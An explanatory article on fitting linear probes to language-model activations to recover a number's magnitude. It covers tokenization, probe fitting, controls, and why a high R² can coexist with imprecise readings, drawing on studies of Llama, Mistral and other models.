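# Reading a number's magnitude from a language model's activations with linear probes

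## Numbers inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. To do this, it converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can search for information about the text. When the text contains a number such as 4,812, researchers can look for its magnitude, which is how large the number is rather than which digits spell it. They usually use a linear probe, a simple formula that they fit to a trained model's activations to predict the magnitude. These probes recover a number's approximate magnitude from many models. Researchers disagree on whether the models use this magnitude to calculate, and on whether its imprecision explains the sums that models get wrong.

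Probing requires access to the activations, so nearly all the evidence comes from models whose weights (the values learned in training) anyone can download. Two that appear often in this literature are Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion weights, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, with about seven billion. Both are small and old by the standards of 2026, and both make enough arithmetic mistakes to study. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that Llama 3 8B adds seven two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time.

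### How a number becomes tokens

A separate program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, before the model processes it. Llama 3 has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, so 833 is a single token. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so 833 becomes 8, 3 and 3. Mistral's tokenizer also adds a token for the leading space, so 100 takes four tokens there and one in Llama 3, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026).

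Llama 3 also has to split numbers above 999. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left and leaves any remainder as a shorter token, so 4812 becomes 481 and 2. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this rule for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as well. The split ignores place value, so the token 481 stands for 4,810 in 4812 and for 481,000 in 481205. A comma changes the split. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has no token that mixes digits and commas, so 4,812 becomes 4, the comma, and 812.

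Singh and Strouse used this quirk to measure how much the grouping of digits affects addition. They gave a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 75.6% on plain digits and 97.8% when commas made the groups start from the right. Most of the lost accuracy came from sums whose answer is longer than either addend, because the three-digit groups of the answer then no longer match those of the inputs. Without commas, the model got about 8% of these sums right, and nearly every wrong answer had its first three digits right and its fourth digit wrong. Commas don't change a number's magnitude, so tokenization can produce errors that have no obvious connection to magnitude.

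Developers have not settled on one scheme for splitting numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026), the Qwen models and the early Llama models use single-digit tokens, while the newer Llama models and the open GPT models use tokens of up to three digits. When Yang and colleagues trained models of 0.1 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on addition and multiplication, single-digit tokens did as well as or better than the alternatives. Because of these differences, a probing result from one model may not carry over to another that splits the same number differently.

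### Layers, hidden states and the last token

The model looks up a starting vector for each token, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

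vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The running vector for a token is called the residual stream. Its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state, or activation, which probes take as input. Because each layer only adds to the stream, information from an early layer can persist through many later ones, whether or not those layers use it.

Attention lets a token's vector take in information only from that token and the tokens before it; *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the formal statement. Mistral 7B uses one token per digit, so its hidden state at the second digit of 4812 can reflect 48 but not the 1 and the 2 that follow. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tested how a number's value builds up across its digits, using eight-digit numbers in Mistral 7B and two LLaMA-2 models that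 also use one token per digit. At each digit they could read out the value of the number so far, such as roughly 123 at the third digit of 12345678. The last token is the first place where the whole number can be available, and researchers usually take their reading there.

When a number spans several tokens, the last token does not initially carry information about the whole number. Llama 3's tokenizer splits 4812 into the tokens 481 and 2, and the starting vector for 2 is the same as in any other text. Attention takes some layers to bring in information about 481. Levy and Geva probed numbers up to 2,000 at the last token and found low accuracy in the first three layers of both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which they attributed to this delay.

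### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the entries of the hidden state and w₁ to w_d are the probe's weights. Researchers choose weights that bring the predictions close to the true values on a set of example numbers, then test the formula on numbers they held back. The weights define one direction in the space of hidden states, and the prediction depends only on how far along that direction a state lies.

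The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a more flexible formula could itself compute the property from other information in the hidden state, and its success would then reflect the probe's computation more than the model's. The restriction helps less with numbers, because a weighted sum can compute a number's value from its digits. If a hidden state held only the four digits of 4812, each as a quantity along its own direction, a linear probe could still return the exact value with weights of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. For this reason, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), which argues for an internal magnitude scale, treats the evidence for digit encodings as the most serious threat to taking such a scale at face value.

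A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about the number, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use the information the probe detects, and that the probe may rely on something that only correlates with the target. A magnitude probe could rely on the number's length, for example, because longer numbers are larger.

To test whether a model uses a value that a probe can read, researchers have to interfere with the model. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run and observe whether the output changes. Zhu and colleagues used both probing and patching on addition questions. In LLaMA-2-7B, they could read an input number's value at every token after the number, including ordinary words. When they patched the non-number tokens in Mistral 7B, the answer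 hardly changed, except at the final token of the prompt, where the model appears to hold its result. They concluded that the model carries the value at most positions without calculating from it. The evidence is a little weaker because the probing and patching results come from different models, but it illustrates that a value can be readable at positions where the model makes little use of it.

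A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) probed for the digits of a three-digit sum just before the model wrote it. Probes identified every digit with high accuracy in Llama 3, which must write all three digits as one token. Mistral and Google's Gemma write the hundreds digit first, and just before they did so, probes identified the units digit less than 24% of the time. The most natural explanation is that these models had not yet worked out the units digit, but they may instead have held it in a form the probe could not detect. For this reason, *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats a failed probe as poor evidence that information is absent.

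### What counts as recovering 4,812

The claim that a model "encodes the value" of a number can mean quite different things. In the weakest sense, a probe only has to recover the order of numbers from the model's activations. For example, a probe that returns 5,300 for 4,812 and 5,100 for 4,799 gets both values wrong but ranks the two numbers correctly.

The relative error of an approximate reading is its distance from the true value, divided by the true value. A reading of 4,860 for 4,812 is off by about 1%. An error of this size is too large to identify the exact number, since 97 whole numbers lie within 1% of 4,812. It can also reverse the order of two close numbers, such as 4,812 and 4,799.

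Many probes predict a number's log-magnitude, the logarithm of its value, instead of the value itself. In base 2, the log-magnitude of 4,812 is about 12.23. Equal ratios are equal distances on this scale, so doubling a number always adds 1, whether from 48 to 96 or from 4,812 to 9,624. Adding 100 to 4,812 raises its log-magnitude by only 0.03, whereas adding 100 to 12 raises it by more than 3. Small errors in log-magnitude therefore become large absolute errors when the number is large.

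Recovering the exact value means getting every digit right, which requires far more precision than the other targets. To distinguish 4,812 from its neighbours by rounding, a probe for log-magnitude would have to be accurate to about 0.00015 on a reading of 12.23. A reading within 1% needs an accuracy of only 0.014, which is roughly a hundred times less precise. Models often get sums right, and sums require exact values, so models cannot be working with rough magnitudes alone.

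Researchers have proposed three main forms in which a hidden state might hold a number:

- On a magnitude line, which Zhu and colleagues defend and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) supports for Mistral 7B, larger numbers lie further along a single direction.
- With separate digits, the account of Levy and Geva, the hidden state holds the units, tens and hundreds digits independently of one another.
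- With periodic waves, which *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports in six models from three families, the hidden state records where the number falls in several repeating cycles, for instance of length 2, 5 and 10.

These forms can coexist. Levy and Geva say themselves that their experiments do not rule out several redundant encodings in the same hidden state.

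### Two kinds of near miss

Wrong answers offer some evidence about which form a model calculates with. Levy and Geva use the sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833. A value near miss is a wrong answer close in size to the right one, such as 831. A digit near miss is a wrong answer that differs in one digit, such as 633, however far away it is in size. Because 831 also differs from 833 in only one digit, that error on its own doesn't show which form the model used. Errors that fit only one category are more informative.

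| Wrong answer for 833 | Distance | Digits that differ | Kind of near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 831 | 2 | units | value and digit |
| 829 | 4 | tens and units | value only |
| 823 | 10 | tens | digit; also within about 1% in value |
| 633 | 200 | hundreds | digit only |

If a model added slightly noisy magnitudes, its answers should scatter around the correct answer, 833, with small errors more common than large ones and 823 no more likely than 824. If it handled each digit separately, it could get one digit wrong and the others right, so an answer of 633 would not be surprising.

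Zhu and colleagues argue that any precision a model loses in encoding its input numbers must cause errors in the later calculation, especially when the numbers are large. Levy and Geva reply that the wrong answers they observe are close to the right answer as strings of digits but often far from it in size. The dispute is over whether the model's internal magnitude is coarse and whether that causes arithmetic errors. An imprecise probe reading does not settle the first question, because the imprecision may come from the probe rather than the hidden state. Even if the magnitude is coarse, it can cause an error only if the model calculates with it.

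## Fitting a linear probe for a number's value

Researchers were fitting probes for number values before the current generation of language models. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to recover numbers from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Two of the embeddings they tested, GloVe and word2vec, give each word a single 300-entry vector that stays the same in every sentence. The team fitted a probe on a random 80% of the integers from 0 to 999 and tested it on the other 20%.

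Linear regression on the GloVe vectors had a root-mean-square error of about 23. Root-mean-square error is roughly the typical gap between the prediction and the true value, with large gaps counting extra. With random vectors instead, the error rose to 275, about as bad as always guessing the average of the range. The GloVe vectors therefore carried information about magnitude, although their training had nothing to do with arithmetic.

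Wallace and colleagues' probes failed on numbers outside their training range. They fitted some probes on numbers from −500 to 500 and tested them on numbers from −2,000 to 2,000. The predictions were accurate inside the training range. Beyond it, those from BERT embeddings mostly stayed near the largest training number, while those from word2vec embeddings fell as the true number rose. A probe's training numbers therefore have to cover the whole range where it will be used.

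### Choosing the prompts and recording the hidden states

Anyone fitting a probe to a language model has to choose the numbers, the text, the token and the layer. Zhu and colleagues published their method at the COLING conference in January 2025, and later researchers have copied or disputed their choices.

The team wrote 9,000 questions, each asking for the sum of two numbers, a and b, with the same number of digits. There are 1,000 questions for each length from 2 to 10 digits. Fixing the count for each length keeps short numbers in the data. If the team had drawn numbers evenly from the whole range, about 90% would have had ten digits and about one in 100,000 would have had five or fewer. Subtraction questions gave similar results. The team left out multiplication and division because the models could hardly do them, with about 0% accuracy on five-digit multiplication.

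They used 7,200 questions (80%) to fit the probes, 900 (10%) for validation and 900 (10%) for testing. A validation set lets researchers make choices without looking at the test set. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, which follows the same method, uses a validation set to pick the layer whose probe works best.

Zhu and colleagues split the questions into training and test sets, which allows the same number to appear in both. There are only 90 two-digit numbers, and about 800 training questions contain them, so almost every two-digit number in the test set also appears in training. A probe could do well on these numbers by memorising them. Repeats are rare from five digits upwards, so this affects only a small part of the range. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting the numbers themselves, and *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* also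 tests its probes only on numbers absent from the training data.

The models were LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral 7B, with no further training. The team ran each question through each model and saved the hidden state of every token at every layer. The main experiments have three targets:

- the value of a, from the hidden state at its last digit
- the value of b, from the hidden state at its last digit
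- the model's own answer, right or wrong, from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt

For each target, the team fitted a separate probe at every layer, so each layer has its own set of weights.

Tokenizers split numbers in different ways, so you can easily record activations from the wrong token. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* reports no mismatches after checking the token position against the original characters in all 295 sentences used with each model.

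### Fitting the weights

Zhu and colleagues used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. It finds the weights w and the constant b that make this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ (log₂ xᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

- xᵢ is the number in question i, and log₂ xᵢ is its log-magnitude, which the probe has to predict.
- hᵢ is the model's hidden state for that number at the chosen layer.
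- w and b are the probe's weights and constant, so w·hᵢ + b is its prediction. In Mistral 7B there are 4,096 weights.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

The first part of the total adds up the squared errors on the training questions. The second part is the penalty, which steers the fit towards small weights. It matters because many different sets of weights can fit the training questions about equally well. Suppose that two entries of the hidden state, h₁ and h₂, are always equal in the training data and match the log-magnitude. The sums 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ and 1,000h₁ − 999h₂ both give the correct prediction. If h₁ is 0.01 higher than h₂ in a new question, the first sum rises by 0.005 and the second by 10. On a log₂ scale, a rise of 10 multiplies the predicted number by 1,024.

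Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for all their probes, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* uses 1. These settings are hard to compare because the effect of λ depends on the size of the hidden state's entries and the number of examples. With λ at 0, the method becomes ordinary least squares.

Zhu and colleagues predict log₂ x because, they say, regression on raw values can give wrong results when the numbers cover such a wide range. The regression minimizes squared errors, and large numbers can produce enormous ones. Predicting a value 1% too high for 5,000,000,000 is an error of 50 million, and its square is 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Predicting 5,000 for 50 is a far worse mistake, but the error is only 4,950 and its square is about 25 million. Fitting to raw values therefore favors a slight improvement on ten-digit numbers over almost any accuracy on small ones. On the log₂ scale, a prediction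 1% too high is an error of 0.014 whatever the size of the number, and predicting 5,000 for 50 is an error of 6.6.

Raw values can work as the probe's target when the range is narrow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sequences of numbers between 0 and 999 and used ordinary least squares to fit a probe for the last number in each sequence. They fitted it on 4,500 sequences and tested it on 500. In the early layers, the test R² (the share of the target's variation that the predictions account for) was close to 1. They also probed for the difference between neighbouring numbers in the sequence and reached an R² above 0.8. These differences can be negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the probe could not have used a log₂ target.

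Zhu and colleagues' title uses the word "linearly" for how models encode numbers. The word refers to the probe's weighted sum, and the probe's target is still logarithmic. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* reports that Zhu and colleagues found linear targets to work better than logarithmic ones, but they used log₂ x as the target in all their experiments.

Researchers convert a probe's output back into a number by raising 2 to the power of that output. For example, the log₂ of 123 is about 6.94. If the probe returns 6.99 for 123, the reading is 2^6.99, or about 127, which is about 3% too high.

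Running the language model takes most of the computing time. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, extracting the hidden states took a few hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, and fitting and testing all the probes for one model took about 40 minutes.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A hidden state could also hold a number's value in a form that no weighted sum can recover, for example along a curve. Zhu and colleagues looked for this by comparing their linear probes with a small neural network:

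prediction = w₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and b₁ turn the hidden state h into 256 intermediate values, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and w₂ and b₂ combine the results into one prediction. ReLU lets the probe fit a curve. The nonlinear probes showed no clear advantage over the linear ones in any of the three models, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the encoding is linear or close to it.

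This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because overfitting could have cancelled out a real advantage of the nonlinear probe. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, that probe has about a million weights, and the team had 7,200 questions to fit them. A probe of that size can easily overfit, meaning it learns patterns in the training questions that don't hold for new ones.

Wallace and colleagues found that nonlinear probes did much better than linear ones on word embeddings. For numbers from 0 to 999, a three-layer network cut the error from 23 to 14 on GloVe and from 64 to 29 on BERT. One possible reason is that they predicted raw values. If an embedding encodes a number's logarithm linearly, only a nonlinear probe can convert it into the raw value. Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted the logarithm, so they did not have to make this conversion. The two teams also studied very different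 vectors, so this explanation is uncertain.

A linear probe is also less likely than a small neural network to compute or memorise the answer itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared the two on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. The linear probes were about as accurate but less able to learn arbitrary labels for the words.

### Checking what the probe adds

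Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, because the probe itself may compute the property. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has seen test questions during training, makes this point.

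Wallace and colleagues fitted a three-layer probe to the output of an untrained network with random weights that reads numbers character by character. For numbers from 0 to 999, the probe's error was about 10, lower than for any of the four pre-trained embeddings they tested, where it ranged from 13 to 29. The untrained network had learned nothing about numbers, but its output preserved the digits in a usable form, and the probe learned to compute the values from them.

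Zhu and colleagues used a different control. For each question, they generated a random number c that did not appear in the prompt but had the same number of digits as a and b. They fitted probes for c from the same hidden states. If the probes for a were no more accurate than the probes for c, they would be reading only the number of digits.

A probe can have a high R² on this dataset even if it reads values very roughly. Suppose the numbers are spread evenly within each length and a probe detects only how many digits a number has. Its best estimate would typically be off by a factor of about 1.8, yet its R² would be about 0.99, because most of the variation in log₂ x comes from the difference between two-digit and ten-digit numbers. The comparison with c is therefore more informative. The probes for a and b had consistently lower errors than the probes for c, so the hidden states contain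 more information about a number than its length. Probes for b at tokens before b appears did about as badly as those for c, as expected, since the model has not yet seen b.

This control doesn't test for memorising, because c is new in every question and a probe has no fixed pairing of numbers and labels to learn. Hewitt and Liang's control task does test for it, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises that task for testing little else. The best possible solution to the task is a lookup table that returns the label each word had in training and guesses the most common label for any other word. A study with many repeated short numbers would benefit from both controls, because they test for different things.

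As a control, Chowdhury and colleagues tried to predict the last number in a sequence from the hidden state at a much earlier token. These probes did far worse than the real ones, which suggests that the information is specific to the last number's own position. However, the paper describes the control inconsistently, as a probe at the wrong position in the text and as probes trained on shuffled labels in a figure caption.

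### More weights than numbers

A probe with enough weights can fit any small set of numbers perfectly, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. A weighted sum of a hidden state's 4,096 entries can match any 26 target values exactly, as long as the 26 hidden states are linearly independent.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* had this problem when it fitted probes to 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, whose hidden states each have 4,096 entries. The probes had an R² of 1.0 at every layer. They would have fitted 26 random targets equally well, so the score does not show whether the models encode magnitude. The paper calls the fit degenerate and does not use it to choose between layers.

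The paper relies on other checks instead. One finds the direction along which the 26 hidden states vary most, without using the numbers' values, and requires a correlation above 0.80 between position on that direction and log-magnitude. Another compares the effect of changing a hidden state along the probe's direction with the effect of changing it along ten random directions. These checks make it more likely that the probe's direction is related to magnitude, but the direction is not unique, as the paper acknowledges, because many others would fit 26 numbers equally well.

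The usual remedy is to test on numbers that the probe has not seen. A probe that fits by chance will then fail, however good its training score. The studies above differ a great deal in how many examples they have for each weight:

| Study | Data | Training examples | Entries in the hidden state | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | addition questions, Mistral 7B | 7,200 | 4,096 | log₂ x |
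| Chowdhury and colleagues | number sequences, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,500 | 4,096 | raw value |
| *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* | scientific papers, Mistral 7B | 4,000 | 4,096 | log₂ x |
| *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* | 26 numbers, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | 26 numbers | 4,096 | logarithm of x |

The probe for scientific papers also has more weights than examples, so it could fit its training data almost perfectly. Its R² of 0.51 is still meaningful because it comes from 500 numbers held out from fitting. A probe fitted to more examples may score higher.

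### Changing the notation or the surrounding text

A probe that does well on new numbers can still fail when they are written in a different notation from the numbers it was fitted on. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested this in Mistral 7B using comparisons such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A probe fitted on ordinary notation had an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary notation. A probe fitted on both had an R² above 0.998 on each.

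The probe reads the last token, which carries different information in each notation. In 580 the last token is part of the number's digits, whereas in 5.7 × 10² it is the exponent, which gives the magnitude to within a factor of ten. A probe fitted only on scientific notation could rely heavily on the exponent, which would not help with 580. The choice of layer may also have contributed, since the best probes for scientific notation came from later layers.

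The combined probe could score well even if Mistral 7B represented the two notations along different directions, because a single weighted sum could add those directions together and predict both kinds of number. Its high score therefore doesn't establish that the model has one magnitude scale for both notations. Each probe partly succeeds on the other notation, which suggests that the two directions overlap to some extent, but they need not be the same.

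The surrounding text also affects how well a probe fits. The same paper's probe for numbers from scientific papers is the one with an R² of 0.51. The paper suggests that numbers play many roles in real text and that the model may hold them along different directions depending on the role. The low R² may also be due to the shortage of training examples.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* tested whether probes transfer between kinds of text. It used Llama 3.2 1B and sinusoidal probes, which identify a number from a pattern of waves instead of predicting its magnitude. It fitted some probes on synthetic arithmetic prompts and others on natural text, including recipes, legal documents, medical codes and maths word problems. Both sets of probes worked well on new numbers in the kind of text they were fitted on. The probes fitted on natural text also worked well on arithmetic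 prompts, but those fitted on arithmetic prompts did poorly on natural text.

If linear magnitude probes behave in the same way, the probes that Zhu and colleagues fitted on addition questions may not be reliable on ordinary prose. Fitting on natural text would be safer, though the advantage may be smaller than this experiment suggests. More than 80% of the roughly 700,000 passages in the natural-text collection come from datasets of maths problems and numerical reading comprehension. If the training data kept these proportions, the natural-text probes had already been fitted on a lot of text that resembles arithmetic prompts.

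## Measuring how precise the recovered value is

Researchers use several measures to report how well a probe reads numbers, and these can give very different impressions of the same probe.

### Five measures of a probe's error

All five measures compare a probe's predictions with the true values for numbers not used to fit it. Below, yᵢ is the true log₂ of number i, ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction, and ȳ is the average of the true values.

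- **Pearson correlation (ρ)** measures how closely the predictions and the true values follow a straight line. It is 1 when every point lies exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.
- **R²** is 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)². It compares the probe's squared errors with those of a guesser who always answers ȳ.
- **Mean squared error in log space** is the average of (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)². Its square root is a typical error in log₂ units, and raising 2 to that power turns it into a factor.
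- **Median relative error** is 2^m − 1, where m is the median of |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|. Half of the readings are closer than this and half are further away.
- **Accuracy within 1%** is the share of readings that differ from the true number by less than 1% of it.

The formula for median relative error comes from *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. It treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so if the true value is 4,812, readings of 9,624 and 2,406 both count as 100% errors. Zhu and colleagues added accuracy within 1% to the standard measures, saying that mathematical problems require a precise understanding of numbers. Their printed formula leaves out the absolute value, which would make every underestimate count as accurate, but their description makes the intended meaning clear.

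Each measure has limitations. Correlation is unaffected by a constant bias, so a probe that returned exactly double every number would have a perfect score. R² depends on how widely the test numbers are spread as well as on the errors. A few very bad readings can dominate the mean squared error. The median error does not reflect how bad the worst half of the readings are. Accuracy within 1% treats an error of 2% the same as one of 200%.

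### High R² with imprecise readings

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on addition questions, the probes had very high correlation and R² at every layer of LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral 7B, but at every layer fewer than half of their predictions were within 1% of the true number. As the models read more digits of an eight-digit number, the share within 1% fell while R² stayed stable.

Mistral 7B did better than the LLaMA-2 models on all the measures, and it is also better at arithmetic. LLaMA-2-13B did no better than LLaMA-2-7B. Zhu and colleagues infer that the ability to encode numbers varies more with model family than with size, although they base this on only three models.

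They offer two explanations for the imprecision. The models may encode numbers in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can only approximate, or the encoding itself may be imprecise. Their small neural networks did no better than the linear probes, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

The fitting may also be responsible. With 7,200 training questions and 4,096 weights, ordinary least squares would, under textbook assumptions, make errors on new numbers about 1.5 times as large as those of the best possible weighted sum. The ridge penalty may reduce this. A different kind of probe can also do much better. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues report near-perfect decoding from the vectors that models look up for number tokens.

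### Why a rough reading can have a high R²

The R² is high largely because of which numbers were tested. Zhu and colleagues used the same number of questions for each length from 2 to 10 digits, so we can calculate what a given R² means on their dataset.

Any number with d digits is 10^(d−1) times some value m between 1 and 10. For example, 4,812 is 1,000 × 4.812. Its logarithm is therefore a sum of two parts:

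log₂ x = (d − 1) × log₂ 10 + log₂ m

The first part depends only on the length. The second depends on the digits and is spread in almost the same way at every length, so the variances of the two parts add up:

1. The nine lengths are equally common, so the variance of d is (9² − 1)/12, or about 6.67. Each extra digit adds log₂ 10, or about 3.32, to the logarithm. The length therefore contributes 6.67 × 3.32², which is about 73.6.
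2. Within each length, the numbers are spread evenly, so m is spread evenly between 1 and 10. The variance of log₂ m is then about 0.72.
3. The total variance is about 74.3, and R² on this dataset is 1 − (mean squared error)/74.3.

A probe that read only the number of digits would have a mean squared error of 0.72, which gives the R² of about 0.99 mentioned earlier. The remaining 0.01 covers all the variation among numbers with the same number of digits, such as 1,000 and 9,999. Even an R² of 0.998 corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.149, which is a typical error of 0.39 in log₂, or a factor of about 1.3. A typical reading for 4,812 might therefore be 3,700 or 6,300.

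Keeping the typical error to 1%, or 0.0144 in log₂, requires an R² of about 0.999997. Even getting half of the readings within 1% requires an R² of about 0.999994, if the errors follow a bell curve. An R² that looks almost perfect on a graph can be far below this level, so Zhu and colleagues' two results are compatible.

The table gives all five measures for four imaginary probes on the same dataset. In the third row, the predictions are equally likely to be too high or too low.

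| Imaginary probe | ρ | R² | Mean squared error (log₂) | Median relative error | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns double the true number | 1 | 0.987 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Reads only the number of digits | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.72 | 58% | 1% |
| Exact for 95% of numbers, off by a factor of ten for the rest | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.55 | 0% | 95% |
| Errors on a bell curve, typically a factor of 1.3 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.15 | 20% | 3% |

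The last probe has the highest R² and the lowest mean squared error, but its estimate is within 1% of the true value for only 3% of numbers. The third probe is that accurate for 95% of numbers, but its R² is lower because its rare errors are large.

R² can also mislead on a narrower range. Chowdhury and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to continue sequences of numbers between 0 and 999, each with a repeating pattern of small steps. The model's own answers had an average error of 4.27 and an R² of 0.9958, which they describe as strong pattern recognition. However, the steps it had to predict were only 1 to 9 in either direction. A program that ignored the pattern and repeated the last number would have an average error of about 5. If the sequences were spread evenly over the range, the program's R² would be about 0.9996, higher than the model's.

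The same team's probe for step size had an R² just above 0.8. Because steps vary far less than the numbers themselves, an R² of 0.8 on the steps corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5, while an R² of 0.99 on numbers spread evenly from 0 to 999 corresponds to a typical error of about 29.

### Synthetic prompts and scientific papers

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports a median relative error, which is easier to interpret. On its synthetic comparison questions, the best probe for Mistral 7B had a median error of 2.3%. For a number like 4,812, half of the readings would fall between about 4,704 and 4,923. A median error of 2.3% also means that fewer than half of the readings are within 1%, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' result for the same model.

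For numbers in scientific papers, the median relative error was 19.06%, and R² fell to 0.51. At that error, half of the probe's estimates of 4,812 would fall between about 4,040 and 5,730.

The paper attributes the gap partly to the variety of roles that numbers play in scientific text. It also attributes the low 2.3% error to probes overfitting to the synthetic questions, which all have the same wording. If so, 19% is closer to the error to expect from a linear probe on ordinary text. The paper suggests trying a small neural network, or several linear probes that each cover a different role.

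The synthetic questions used whole numbers and positive powers of ten, while the numbers from papers all had a decimal point or were in scientific notation. These also included negative powers of ten, so this probe had to cover values far below 1 as well. The model read the numbers from papers in documents of up to 30,000 tokens.

The shortage of training examples may also contribute to the 19%. Least squares is least reliable when there are about as many examples as weights, as there are here. A ridge penalty limits the problem, but a larger training set would show how much of the 19% comes from the model and how much from the fit.

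An R² of 0.51 alongside a median error of 19% suggests that a minority of the probe's errors were very large. If the errors followed a bell curve, these two figures would imply that numbers in scientific papers typically differ from their average by a factor of only about 1.45. Real papers contain a much wider range of numbers, so the worst errors were probably larger than a bell curve would predict, and the median does not show how large.

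This probe has a smaller median error than the imaginary one that reads only the number of digits, despite its far lower R². Comparing R² values from datasets with different spreads therefore doesn't show which probe is more precise.

### The number a model is about to write

The probes so far read numbers that already appear in the prompt. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried to read the number a model was about to write. They worked mainly with LLaMA-2-7B, which writes one digit at a time. Its first token is 4 whether it goes on to write 4812 or 48.12, and the size of the number becomes visible only when the model writes a decimal point or stops. A probe that recovers the size before the model writes the first digit must be using information about later tokens.

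They gave the model sequences of numbers separated by commas, such as points on a noisy wave, and had it predict the next number. For each sequence, they recorded three targets: the model's answer when it always picks the most likely next token, and the mean and median of 100 randomly sampled answers. The combined dataset had about 66,000 sequences, with values between -10,000 and 10,000.

The probes were small neural networks rather than linear maps. Their input was the last prompt token's hidden states from the last eight layers, concatenated into a vector of 32,768 entries. One network picked the power of ten, and another estimated the value on that scale. Splitting the task this way stops the largest numbers from dominating the fit.

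The first network identified the order of magnitude with over 90% accuracy. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a sequence such as 812, 840, 797 already suggests that the next number will be in the hundreds. The finer results are more informative, since Piskorz and colleagues compared them with simple guesses from the input. On sequences with values between −1 and 1, the typical errors, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared errors, were:

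| Method | Error for the mean of 100 answers | Error for the likeliest-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Guessing the average of the sequence | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Guessing the last number in the sequence | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The probe clearly recovers some information beyond what the input reveals, but its readings are still coarse. The prompts in this dataset gave numbers to four decimal places. For an answer such as 0.4812, a typical reading could be 0.36 or 0.60, so even the first decimal place is uncertain. This fits the results of *The Lookahead Limitation* on the units digit of three-digit sums.

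A network of this size might also forecast the sequence itself instead of reading the model's forecast. The probe's estimates were much closer to the model's median answer, with a mean squared error of 0.006, than to the true next number, for which the probe and the model each had an error of about 0.055. However, two good forecasters would also agree with each other more than with the truth, because the sequences contain random noise that no forecaster can predict.

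When Piskorz and colleagues trained a single ordinary network on the same hidden states, the mean squared error for the likeliest-token answer rose from 0.015 to 0.026, and to 0.040 when the network predicted logarithms. The hidden states had not changed, so part of the single network's error came from the probe.

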